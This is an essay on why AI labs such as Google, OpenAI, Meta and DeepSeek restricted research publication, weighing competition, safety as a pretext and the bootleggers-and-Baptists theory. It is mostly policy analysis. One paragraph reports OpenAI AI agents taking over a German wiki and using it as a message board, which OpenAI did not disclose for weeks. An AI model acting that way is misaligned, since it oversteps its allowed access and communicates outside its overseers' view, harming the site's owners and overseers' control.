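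That selection may show in the papers companies still submit to conferences. Industry papers are better documented, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that one reason is that companies submit work whose code and data no longer give them an advantage. The study can't test this because nobody outside the companies can count the papers they decided not to submit.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the new rules the end of an era of openness and doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold as readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used it. Her worry may be overstated, because the reported embargo concerns generative AI, where Google faces competitors, and protein research doesn't threaten its search business.

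Secrecy still makes it harder to keep researchers. An unnamed scientist described being unable to publish as "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the restrictions led some researchers to leave. In August, Fortune (2026) found Google DeepMind struggling to retain top researchers and trying to catch up with competitors for the second time in four years. It also described an employee revolt over defense work and an unpopular reorganization, so the publication rules aren't the only cause. Apple gave in to similar pressure over secrecy in 2016. Google has apparently decided that it can bear the loss of staff, as one would expect if each month of lead has become much more valuable.

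### A forecast from 2022

Cottier, the researcher Turc spoke to, predicted much of this in late 2022, before Google changed its rules. He had examined nine language models comparable to GPT-3. Their developers mostly withheld the weights and training data, and five of the nine withheld the training code. But the developers, including the leading companies, almost always published the design and training settings. Cottier's best guess was that publishing these details made results credible and so helped attract good researchers.

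He didn't expect it to last. He was 70% confident that in every year until AI transformed society, the three leading developers of language models would be more closed on average than they were when he wrote. He had Google, DeepMind and OpenAI in mind, but meant whichever three were leading at the time. He was less sure about Google because its decisions had varied so much, and gave a 65% chance that it would publish its best language models less than before, meaning the models themselves rather than the papers.

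The forecast has held up well for methods. Within months, OpenAI had published the GPT-4 report without the model's size, and Google had its new rule. A correct forecast doesn't prove that its author had the right explanation, and Cottier listed several pressures toward secrecy. Companies would want to keep a technical advantage, protect their intellectual property, avoid the attention of regulators, and reduce the harm and embarrassment that misuse could cause. He expected the technical advantage and intellectual property to outweigh the benefits of openness, and he could predict this without assuming that anyone would become more worried about safety.

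Cottier also expected smaller groups to resent their lack of access. He gave a 70% chance that over the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread its capabilities. He thought Meta was a candidate.

### Meta's reasons for opening and closing

What a company can give away without hurting its business depends on what it sells. Nvidia published the code for training a language model called Megatron, which encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips. It didn't release the weights, which would have let some of those people use the trained model instead of training their own.

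Meta made its money from advertising, so for years it could give models away. When it shared the language model OPT-175B with researchers in 2022, it gave a scientific reason. Meta wrote in its paper that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how large models work and had slowed efforts to reduce bias and toxic output.

By July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was also making a business argument. He wrote in an open letter that Meta didn't rely on selling access to models, so releasing its Llama models wouldn't undercut its revenue the way it would for closed developers. He also wanted to keep Meta from ever depending on a competitor's closed technology, because it had already had to build its apps under Apple's rules. And he claimed that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

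A year later he gave both a safety reason and a commercial reason for being less open. In a July 2025 letter about AI more capable than people, he warned of new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that Meta wondered whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors. By late 2026 Meta was selling access to models whose weights it did not release.

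Meta's record is close to what the competition explanation predicts. It released its models openly while they supported its other businesses, and became more careful when it had models to sell. Even in its open period it kept some of its methods secret, including those behind Llama 4. Releasing weights but not methods makes more sense for a company worried about rivals than for one worried about misuse.

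Still, models became more capable over the same years, so Meta's safety concerns could have grown along with its commercial ones. Meta later signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open weights, which makes safety a little less likely to have been its main reason. Although a company can consistently oppose a legal restriction and withhold its own best model, one would expect Meta to be less relaxed about other developers' releases if fear of misuse had changed its mind.

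### Why DeepSeek kept publishing

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a harder case for this argument, because it competed with the leading labs and still published its methods. Its December 2024 report on the language model V3 gives the model's size (671 billion weights), the amount of training text, and the number and type of chips used, none of which the GPT-4 report contains. A month later DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and described approaches that had failed. It also let anyone download both models.

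Competition doesn't close every lab. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why his company publishes its work. He thought that keeping a model closed gives only a short-lived advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek was protected by its staff's experience, which a rival couldn't get from a paper. He thought the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work. He described openness as more a matter of culture than commerce, but he also thought it earned the company respect and helped it attract people.

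Most of that fits the inequality above. Liang was saying that publishing a paper gives away few months of a lab's lead and greatly helps its hiring and reputation. A newcomer like DeepSeek has particular reason to think so. It was trying to catch up with better-known American companies, so it had less of a lead to lose, and without the details, few people would have believed its claim to have trained a strong model cheaply. Google in 2023, by contrast, had a famous name, a huge business to defend and recent experience of a rival using its research.

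DeepSeek was also selective. It published its methods and weights but not its training data, so outsiders who want to rebuild its models have to assemble the data themselves.

The competition explanation has to be narrower to explain this case. Rivalry pushes a lab toward secrecy when the lab is ahead, earns money from its lead and believes its papers would give rivals what they lack. A challenger in the same market may do better by publishing. If this narrower explanation is right, Google and OpenAI would have become secretive without any safety argument, and DeepSeek would too if it took the lead and began to earn substantial money from it. If DeepSeek led the field and still published its methods, that would be difficult to explain by commercial interest alone.

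## The case that safety was a cover

Some critics go further than the competition explanation and say labs used safety to excuse decisions they had made for business reasons. The charge dates back at least to GPT-2. Howard reported in February 2019 that many academics in the field thought OpenAI was withholding the model to generate media hype. Others accuse labs of stoking fear to win rules that suit them, though that charge concerns lobbying more than publication.

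### What would prove it

A stated safety reason is a cover if it didn't affect the decision but served to make it acceptable. A lab might offer one because staff, journalists and regulators would prefer public safety as a reason to the lab's wish to keep its lead over competitors.

An executive who truly fears AI can still use safety as a cover, by keeping a method secret for the money and bringing up the fear afterward. Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, found it "really hard to figure out" whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, believes that AI could save or destroy humanity or has found such beliefs politically useful, as she explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Even proof that he is sincere would not settle why OpenAI withheld something.

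The most direct evidence that safety was a cover would be private messages from the time of the decision in which executives discuss rivals or revenue and never mention harm. Withholding information that people need to protect themselves would also count against a lab, since fear of misuse can't easily explain that. Sometimes an unstated motive, such as avoiding a lawsuit, explains what the lab withheld better than safety does.

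The mere fact that a lab profits from secrecy proves very little. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a cover and a mixture of real motives are equally likely. He would expect the lab to profit in either case, say with a probability of 95% if safety was a cover and 90% if the motives were mixed. Learning that it does profit should raise his estimate of a cover only from 50% to about 51%. A private message three times as likely under a cover would raise it to 75%. (All these numbers are invented.)

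### Secrecy and image at OpenAI

Hao spent three days at OpenAI in August 2019 and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for *MIT Technology Review*. The nonprofit had recently created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes the conclusion of her February 2020 article, that OpenAI was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees." *OpenAI Under Fire*, another summary of her findings, reports that OpenAI kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

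OpenAI's executives told Hao that the mission hadn't changed. They said they were building AI for the benefit of society, without commercial interest, and would be open and collaborative. "And that is not what I found," she told Rogin and Mufson of PBS in 2025, when her book *Empire of AI* came out. She had found a competitive, secretive organization that must have had some plan to make money, given how much Microsoft had just invested.

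These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The investment and the for-profit arm are public facts, and Hao inferred the commercial plan from them. Her account of the secrecy draws on her own visit and on people who mostly spoke anonymously, because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation. French-Owen, a former engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, has since described something similar under his own name. According to Gizmodo, he recalled that engineers couldn't discuss their projects in detail outside the company and that OpenAI divided internal information among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions.

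OpenAI was almost certainly secretive, but Hao's reporting is less helpful in explaining why. In 2019, one of its secret projects was a model trained on both images and text, an approach its leadership considered the most promising route to very capable AI. OpenAI kept even its interns out of the meeting where it announced the work. It could have done that to guard a future product or because it feared a race. In 2020, Hao didn't dismiss OpenAI's humanitarian mission. Rao Kambhampati, a former president of an association of AI researchers and a past critic of OpenAI, thought her article read like a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify that tone.

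### Private messages from 2022

Better documents came out in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk lost at trial, KQED reported, but the case made thousands of pages of internal evidence public.

On October 1, 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the email. Altman hoped to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does," meaning Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded."

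*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes similar messages from that year. In one text, Ilya Sutskever worried that OpenAI wasn't "going far enough to really hurt stability." His colleague Mira Murati wanted to share the technology widely, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But when Stability was about to publish something similar, she objected to rushing out a release whatever the consequences, saying this was "not in line at all with my motivations."

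These messages are the critics' best evidence so far. OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights since 2020, partly on safety grounds, and now its chief executive wanted to give away a model of similar ability because of the effect on rivals. If misuse had been the main reason for withholding GPT-3, one would expect him to explain why it was no longer a problem.

This may have been consistent with concern about safety. Meta had shared OPT-175B with researchers earlier in 2022, and BigScience had released BLOOM, so another model of that class might have added little danger. Someone worried about a race between AI labs could also want to make it harder for new ones to raise money. The messages show that OpenAI's leaders treated openness as a way to hinder competitors in 2022, but not what the same people were thinking when they withheld GPT-3 two years earlier.

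The lawsuit also produced testimony about releases, where safety and profit conflict most directly. Tasha McCauley was on the board that fired Altman in November 2023 (OpenAI soon rehired him). According to Heath, she agreed under questioning that one of the board's reasons was that he had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India, which had gone ahead without review by a joint safety board. McCauley had voted to remove Altman, which may have affected her account, and one skipped review doesn't establish a pattern. Still, this is the sort of behavior one would expect if safety was a cover.

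### Training data and copyright

The risk of copyright suits gives labs a reason to hide their training data, and it is one they seldom mention.

James Vincent, a reporter for The Verge, asked Sutskever about GPT-4's training data the day after OpenAI announced the model in March 2023. By then artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that made image generators. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent reported that Sutskever said "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. Sutskever didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

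The question was reasonable, though his silence isn't an admission. In October 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give authors and news publishers its internal messages about deleting material that came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large online collection of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). OpenAI had argued that the messages were confidential, but the judge found that most of the documents the plaintiffs requested didn't qualify as legal advice.

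The documents about Meta are more explicit. Authors suing the company alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of LibGen to train Llama, and that an employee had admitted to stripping copyright information from the books. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports their claim that Meta removed the information to "conceal widespread copyright infringement." When Meta asked the court to keep parts of the filings secret, the judge decided that the request was meant to avoid bad publicity. His order, reproduced in *Told You Once Already* (2025), quotes a Meta employee's warning that news coverage of a dataset "we know to be pirated" could weaken the company's position with regulators.

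Meta argued that training on the books was fair use and so didn't need the authors' permission, and the judge agreed. By June 2026 the authors were asking to appeal and Meta was opposing them, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). So a company can have a strong interest in hiding its data even when a court later accepts its fair use defense.

Anthropic also hid how it obtained books. In an effort called Project Panama, it bought physical copies and destroyed them while turning them into training data. An internal document quoted in Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* reads, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Landymore thinks Anthropic knew that shredding millions of books would look bad. Anthropic may have been more worried about embarrassment or about lawsuits, but neither concern has much to do with preventing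 misuse.

Copyright is a good explanation for the missing data, but not for everything the labs withheld. The GPT-4 report also omitted the model's size and the number of chips used to train it, and nobody can bring a copyright claim over those. Competition explains these omissions better, and OpenAI admitted to that motive. Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side." A company using safety to disguise its commercial motives would hardly volunteer that those motives mattered more. At most, OpenAI may have given two real reasons, competition and safety, and left out copyright.

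### Research and speech about risk

Concern about misuse is least convincing as an explanation when a company restricts discussion of its own technology's dangers. DeepMind's reported refusal to publish weaknesses in rivals' models is close to an example of this, but there are clearer ones.

In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on large language models. She had written it with four other Google scientists and a researcher at the University of Washington. According to *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), they argued that models trained on huge collections of text absorb human prejudices about race and gender, and that the models' size makes these prejudices hard to find. They also objected to the models' carbon emissions, and thought that work on ever larger models was diverting money from systems that might really understand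 language.

Google's Jeff Dean told staff in a leaked email that the paper didn't meet the company's standards. Gebru and members of her team disputed this. Gebru left Google, and more than 2,200 of its employees signed a letter protesting her treatment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to investigate how she came to leave.

Google had money at stake because its language model BERT helped power its search engine and ran best on chips that other companies could use only by renting them from Google. But Kahn points out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 discussed bias and environmental harm at some length, although GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product. Having a product to protect evidently doesn't force a company to suppress this kind of criticism. Kahn suggests that very large corporations may simply dislike paying people to criticize them in public.

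OpenAI's restrictions on former employees were broader, because they applied to whatever a person might later say. The company asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

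In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that 11 of the 13 signers were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, and that six of the 13 signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could share it instead, they argued, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. They added that whistleblower protections didn't help much, since these mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks weren't regulated yet.

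The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money a person has earned
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

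OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." It had created a hotline for anonymous concerns. It had also said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements, but only after the news site Vox reported on them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) sympathized with the signatories but found their accusations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements might have kept the signatories from giving more detail, so it is hard to tell whether they had little to reveal or weren't free to reveal it.

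Similar complaints continued after OpenAI changed its agreements. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders discusses a 2026 New York Times article in which anonymous sources said Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, stopped or sidelined several studies. Their subjects included AI's environmental impact and ChatGPT's influence on people's choice of career. Lehane explained on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." According to eWeek, OpenAI denied a departing researcher's accusation that it silenced research, and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist.

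Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI went weeks without disclosing a 2026 accident in which a group of its AI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI explained that it had treated such misbehavior "largely as a research question," to be covered in research publications. According to TechRadar, it conceded that it was "past time" to set up a process for disclosing incidents.

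### Control over speech and insincerity

No company in these disputes over speech and research is reported to have claimed that publication would be dangerous. Google criticized a paper's quality, Lehane preferred applied research, and OpenAI said it had lacked a process for reporting incidents. Safety therefore can't have been the cover in these cases, but they do show that companies with products to sell controlled what their staff could say about risk, sometimes to the public's detriment.

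That doesn't prove that the same companies were insincere when they cited safety. Google asked Gebru to withdraw her paper during the period when, by Iulia Turc's account, its managers were holding back language models because they really feared misuse. A manager may worry about what strangers will do with a model and also not want an employee to criticize it in public.

The 2024 letter didn't treat all secrecy as a pretext either. It accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but objected to rules that kept knowledge of risks inside the company. A lab could meet the letter's demands without disclosing how it trained its models.

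The agreements make the labs' account of their motives harder to trust. If former employees could lose a lot of money by criticizing a company, outsiders can't take their silence as evidence that its safety reasons were real.

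## The case that advocates and companies reinforced each other

Secrecy at AI labs may have needed both sincere supporters and profits. On this explanation, people who feared misuse or an AI race gave secrecy a respectable purpose, and companies kept it going because it was profitable. The economist Bruce Yandle developed the underlying theory to explain why governments adopt costly regulations and then keep them.

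### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed federal agencies' proposed rules. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew it, and he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of the costly rules that applied to them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that companies often want protection from competition, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the public.

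His example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competitors that day. The regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the Baptists' moral case lets a politician support the law in public, while the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. He thought neither could succeed alone. The Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. The two groups don't have to meet or approve of each other, because they want the same law for different reasons. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that such alliances "need not be cynical."

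The theory is most useful for predicting a rule's details. Baptists might also have liked a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would never have supported one, because they needed customers. As Yandle put it, they "want to limit competition, not intake." The law that lasts is therefore the version that bootleggers profit from.

He found the same pattern in environmental law. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which clean its smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, as did interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, but western miners of cleaner coal did not benefit. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators put millions of acres of federal forest off limits to logging to protect the spotted owl. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned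 forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier.

These arrangements can end. Yandle expected companies to give up their protection once new technology or changed prices made it a burden, and he observed that saloons were usually open on Sundays after all.

### Andreessen, LeCun and their critics

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. A few weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which applied Yandle's theory to people like Altman. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source developers. In July he said on a podcast that under such rules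 an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people," Fortune (2023) reported.

Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but the law Congress passed left the same banks much larger. He also suspected many Baptists of being bootleggers, because universities and think tanks paid them to worry about AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links behind this accusation. It led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

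Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, connected the charge to open-source AI. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the Financial Times in October 2023, before a British summit on AI safety. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. LeCun then named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He warned that if open-source AI were "regulated out of existence," a few companies would control what everyone reads and watches.

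Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He listed the risks that worried him, including misinformation, misuse and losing control of AI more capable than people, and said it was better to discuss them before the danger was close. This is a reasonable defense of his sincerity, but on Yandle's theory a rule against a real danger can still favor Google.

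Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave better evidence of his sincerity by leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun didn't dispute that Hinton was sincere. According to Business Insider, he answered that Hinton and fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. LeCun didn't use Yandle's terms, but he made the same accusation, that honest people were helping companies with a commercial interest.

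For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts in government, research and advocacy, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors, and two of those experts were doubtful. One said barriers to entry meant little when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

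Some of what the experts described still resembles Yandle's theory. One thought that a company's genuine support for regulation could "be accidentally or purposely co-opted" by others with more selfish aims. Another suggested that large companies want laws that require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

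Much the same argument has continued. By July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all asking for regulation, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. When large labs asked for an antitrust exemption to hold safety talks, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse."

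### Interests on the open side

Andreessen and LeCun also had commercial interests. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. The licensing he opposed would hurt startups most. The firm still uses the bootleggers and Baptists argument on its website to help explain why it set up a political program. LeCun's employer, Meta, was releasing its Llama models when he made his accusation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture serve their own interests, and they mention both men.

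In the summer of 2026, the leaders of Nvidia and Anthropic each backed proposals that suited their own company. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, gathered signatures for the letter supporting open weights. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models. Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic sells access to the kind of model that others would want to distill.

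Openness therefore also has both Baptists, such as researchers who believe that science should be shared, and bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. These interests don't settle which side is right. Andreessen himself wrote that identifying the actors isn't enough and that their arguments should be judged on their merits.

### From laws to publication

Yandle, Andreessen and LeCun were all concerned with laws. Among these sources, one expert comes closest to applying the theory to a lab's own decision not to publish. The expert told Wei and colleagues that the missing details about GPT-4 were an example of companies managing what governments know. The rest of the argument extends Yandle's theory beyond what he claimed.

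Safety advocates could have made secrecy easier for labs by giving them a respectable reason for it. A lab that stops publishing loses benefits such as easier hiring and a good reputation. It will probably lose fewer researchers if it says it is preventing harm than if it says it is protecting a product, at least among researchers who worry about that harm. In the earlier inequality, B > m × v, a respectable reason reduces B, the benefit of publishing, because the lab gives up less by not publishing.

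Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B falls from $20 million to $15 million and the paper gives away six months. The lab now starts withholding once a month of lead is worth $2.5 million instead of $3.3 million, so it becomes secretive earlier than it would have for money alone. The profits can then pay for more safety research, and the advocates' employer has good reason to take this particular advice.

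Safety arguments make the most difference when the commercial reason for secrecy is weak. If a month of lead is worth $10 million, the paper costs the lab $60 million, and the lab will keep quiet with or without a safety argument. Apple had only a commercial reason for its ban on publishing, and dropped it in 2016 when it hurt hiring. Google's 2023 rule that products come before papers apparently didn't need a safety argument either, but it lasted, and DeepMind's restrictions became tighter. Yandle's claim that it takes both advocates and companies looks right for Apple and doubtful for Google after ChatGPT. If advocates made an important difference, it was probably in the years before AI products earned much.

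Withholding research also differs from Sunday closing because it was voluntary. A closing law shuts every bar in town, including those whose owners object, while a lab that withholds a method restricts only itself, and a rival such as DeepSeek can keep publishing. The lab gains because others can't copy its work, and it can change its policy without a vote. The company therefore has more control over the details of the restriction than a bootlegger had. Baptists who help pass a law can sometimes get a clause that the bootleggers dislike, but advocates at a lab can only persuade its managers or complain.

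Advocates also have difficulty monitoring the arrangement. Outsiders can't see which methods a lab has withheld or whether those methods are dangerous, and the staff who know have often signed confidentiality agreements. A Sunday ban on alcohol sales is easier to monitor because anyone can see whether a bar is open.

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were separate groups, but at AI labs the same people often had both commercial and moral motives. Yandle applied his theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, where he wrote that Altman's appeal to the Senate "may well be altruistic—who can know?" He thought the appeal also marked Altman as a potential bootlegger, since a company that helps write the standards gets an advantage over later entrants. He described bootleggers and Baptists in AI as now sitting together in the open.

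An executive who fears a race and also wants to stay ahead can argue for secrecy without lying. Such an executive will find the argument for secrecy easy to accept, and will look harder for flaws in an argument for delaying a product. The person who believes in the safety case and the person who profits from it can be the same, so it is fairly pointless to sort people at the labs into believers and opportunists. It is more useful to look at which kinds of restraint they keep.

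### Which restraints should last

Like a bootlegger who wants to limit competition but not drinking, a lab in the same position wants to limit what rivals learn but not how many people use its model. If the reinforcement explanation is right, labs will keep the restraints that help their business and resist those that hurt it, even when both began with the same worry.

| Restraint | Possible safety benefit | Effect on the lab's business | Prediction |
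|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights private | Users can't strip out safeguards | Protects sales of hosted access | Kept |
| Withholding training methods | Rivals advance more slowly | Protects the lab's lead | Kept, and extended to harmless details |
| Delaying a finished model | More time to find and fix dangers | Loses sales and lets rivals launch first | Shortened when rivals are close |
| Allowing outside audits | Others can check the lab's claims | May reveal secrets or force a delay | Resisted or narrowed |

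Companies' responses to proposed laws roughly fit the last two rows. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Opposing one bill doesn't prove much, since a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. But the experts who feared weak rules expected this kind of resistance.

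Labs could also omit harmless details from papers because a blanket rule is easier to apply than case-by-case judgment. Yandle noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A lab's managers have the same incentive to forbid all disclosure of a model's design rather than judge whether each detail would help an attacker. MIRI also made secrecy its default, though it had no product to protect. A blanket rule is therefore only weak evidence of a commercial motive, but it becomes stronger evidence if the lab makes exceptions when publication would help its business.

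### Absorption and dilution

The partnership between advocates and companies could change restraint in publishing in two ways. One is absorption, in which a practice begun for safety continues mainly because it is profitable. For example, a developer might first limit a model to hosted access, keeping it on its own servers, because it fears misuse, then find that customers will pay for that access. Years later the fear may have faded, but the company would still have a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

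Absorption isn't necessarily bad for safety. A company that depends on its weights for revenue will guard them carefully, which helps keep attackers out whatever the company's motive. But once a practice is absorbed, whether the company keeps it depends on profit rather than danger. The company may continue it after the danger has passed or stop while the danger is growing, just as Yandle expected companies to drop a protective rule that had become a burden. Altman's 2022 proposal to give away a model about as capable as GPT-3 to discourage rivals is a small example.

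The other outcome is dilution, in which a safety norm keeps its name but requires less. For example, a lab might promise to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. The first time, outside experts take three months to do it. A few years later, the lab's own staff take one week, and the lab still announces that the model passed its safety tests. Absorption and dilution can happen at the same company at once, since a company can profit from both stricter secrecy and lighter testing.

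Critics from different camps saw something like dilution in a federal safety bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the proposal "remarkably self-serving." Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger safety rules, also objected, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, and didn't contain everything the company wanted in law.

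A high threshold counts as dilution only if the company had earlier asked for a stricter rule or the bill would replace a stricter one. The dispute does show that advocates won't accept a rule just because it is called a safety rule. In Yandle's account, the Baptists monitor enforcement, but here at least one advocate was examining the terms before there was a rule to enforce.

### A theory that fits too much

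Almost every rule that lasts is profitable for somebody and has some honest supporters, so it is easy to find bootleggers and Baptists behind any rule after the fact. Yandle wrote cheerfully that "They are everywhere," but it is worrying when a theory's examples can be found everywhere. He also counted the European Union as a bootlegger when it resisted a carbon-trading plan that would have saved the United States money.

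The problem is worse for voluntary secrecy, because companies seldom keep up an unprofitable practice for long. An observer therefore learns very little from finding that a surviving practice is profitable. The theory has to predict something that the other explanations don't.

The reinforcement theory differs from the competition and cover explanations on what would have happened without the advocates. If safety arguments reinforced secrecy, labs where those arguments were common should have restricted publication earlier or more completely than equally commercial labs where they were rare. If both groups restricted it at the same time and to the same extent, the advocates contributed nothing. Google's 2023 rule counts somewhat against the theory, though OpenAI's example could have made secrecy seem more normal by then.

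The theory and the safety explanation differ on whether a lab would sustain restraint that loses it money. Suppose a lab let outsiders audit its tests, published harmless but commercially valuable methods, and delayed valuable models for months while a rival took its customers. If it kept this up for years, profit could not explain why its restraint lasted. One short delay would be much weaker evidence, because a lab can gain enough in reputation to make up for the lost sales.

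## Which reason came first at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders discussed withholding dangerous technology before OpenAI existed. The first warning on record to them that open research helped a competitor came more than two years later. In the meantime they published research, partly because it helped them hire. Most of the correspondence that shows this became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages from court documents and OpenAI's own posts.

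### A second key for dangerous releases

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Rivalry with Google was therefore part of the project from the start, though at first it wasn't an argument for secrecy. In June Altman proposed a lab that would treat safety as a "first-class requirement" and have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't." Musk replied, "Agree on all."

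Altman became more specific that autumn. In October he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On November 20 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity." Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk objected to the proposed nonprofit structure and didn't mention the rule.

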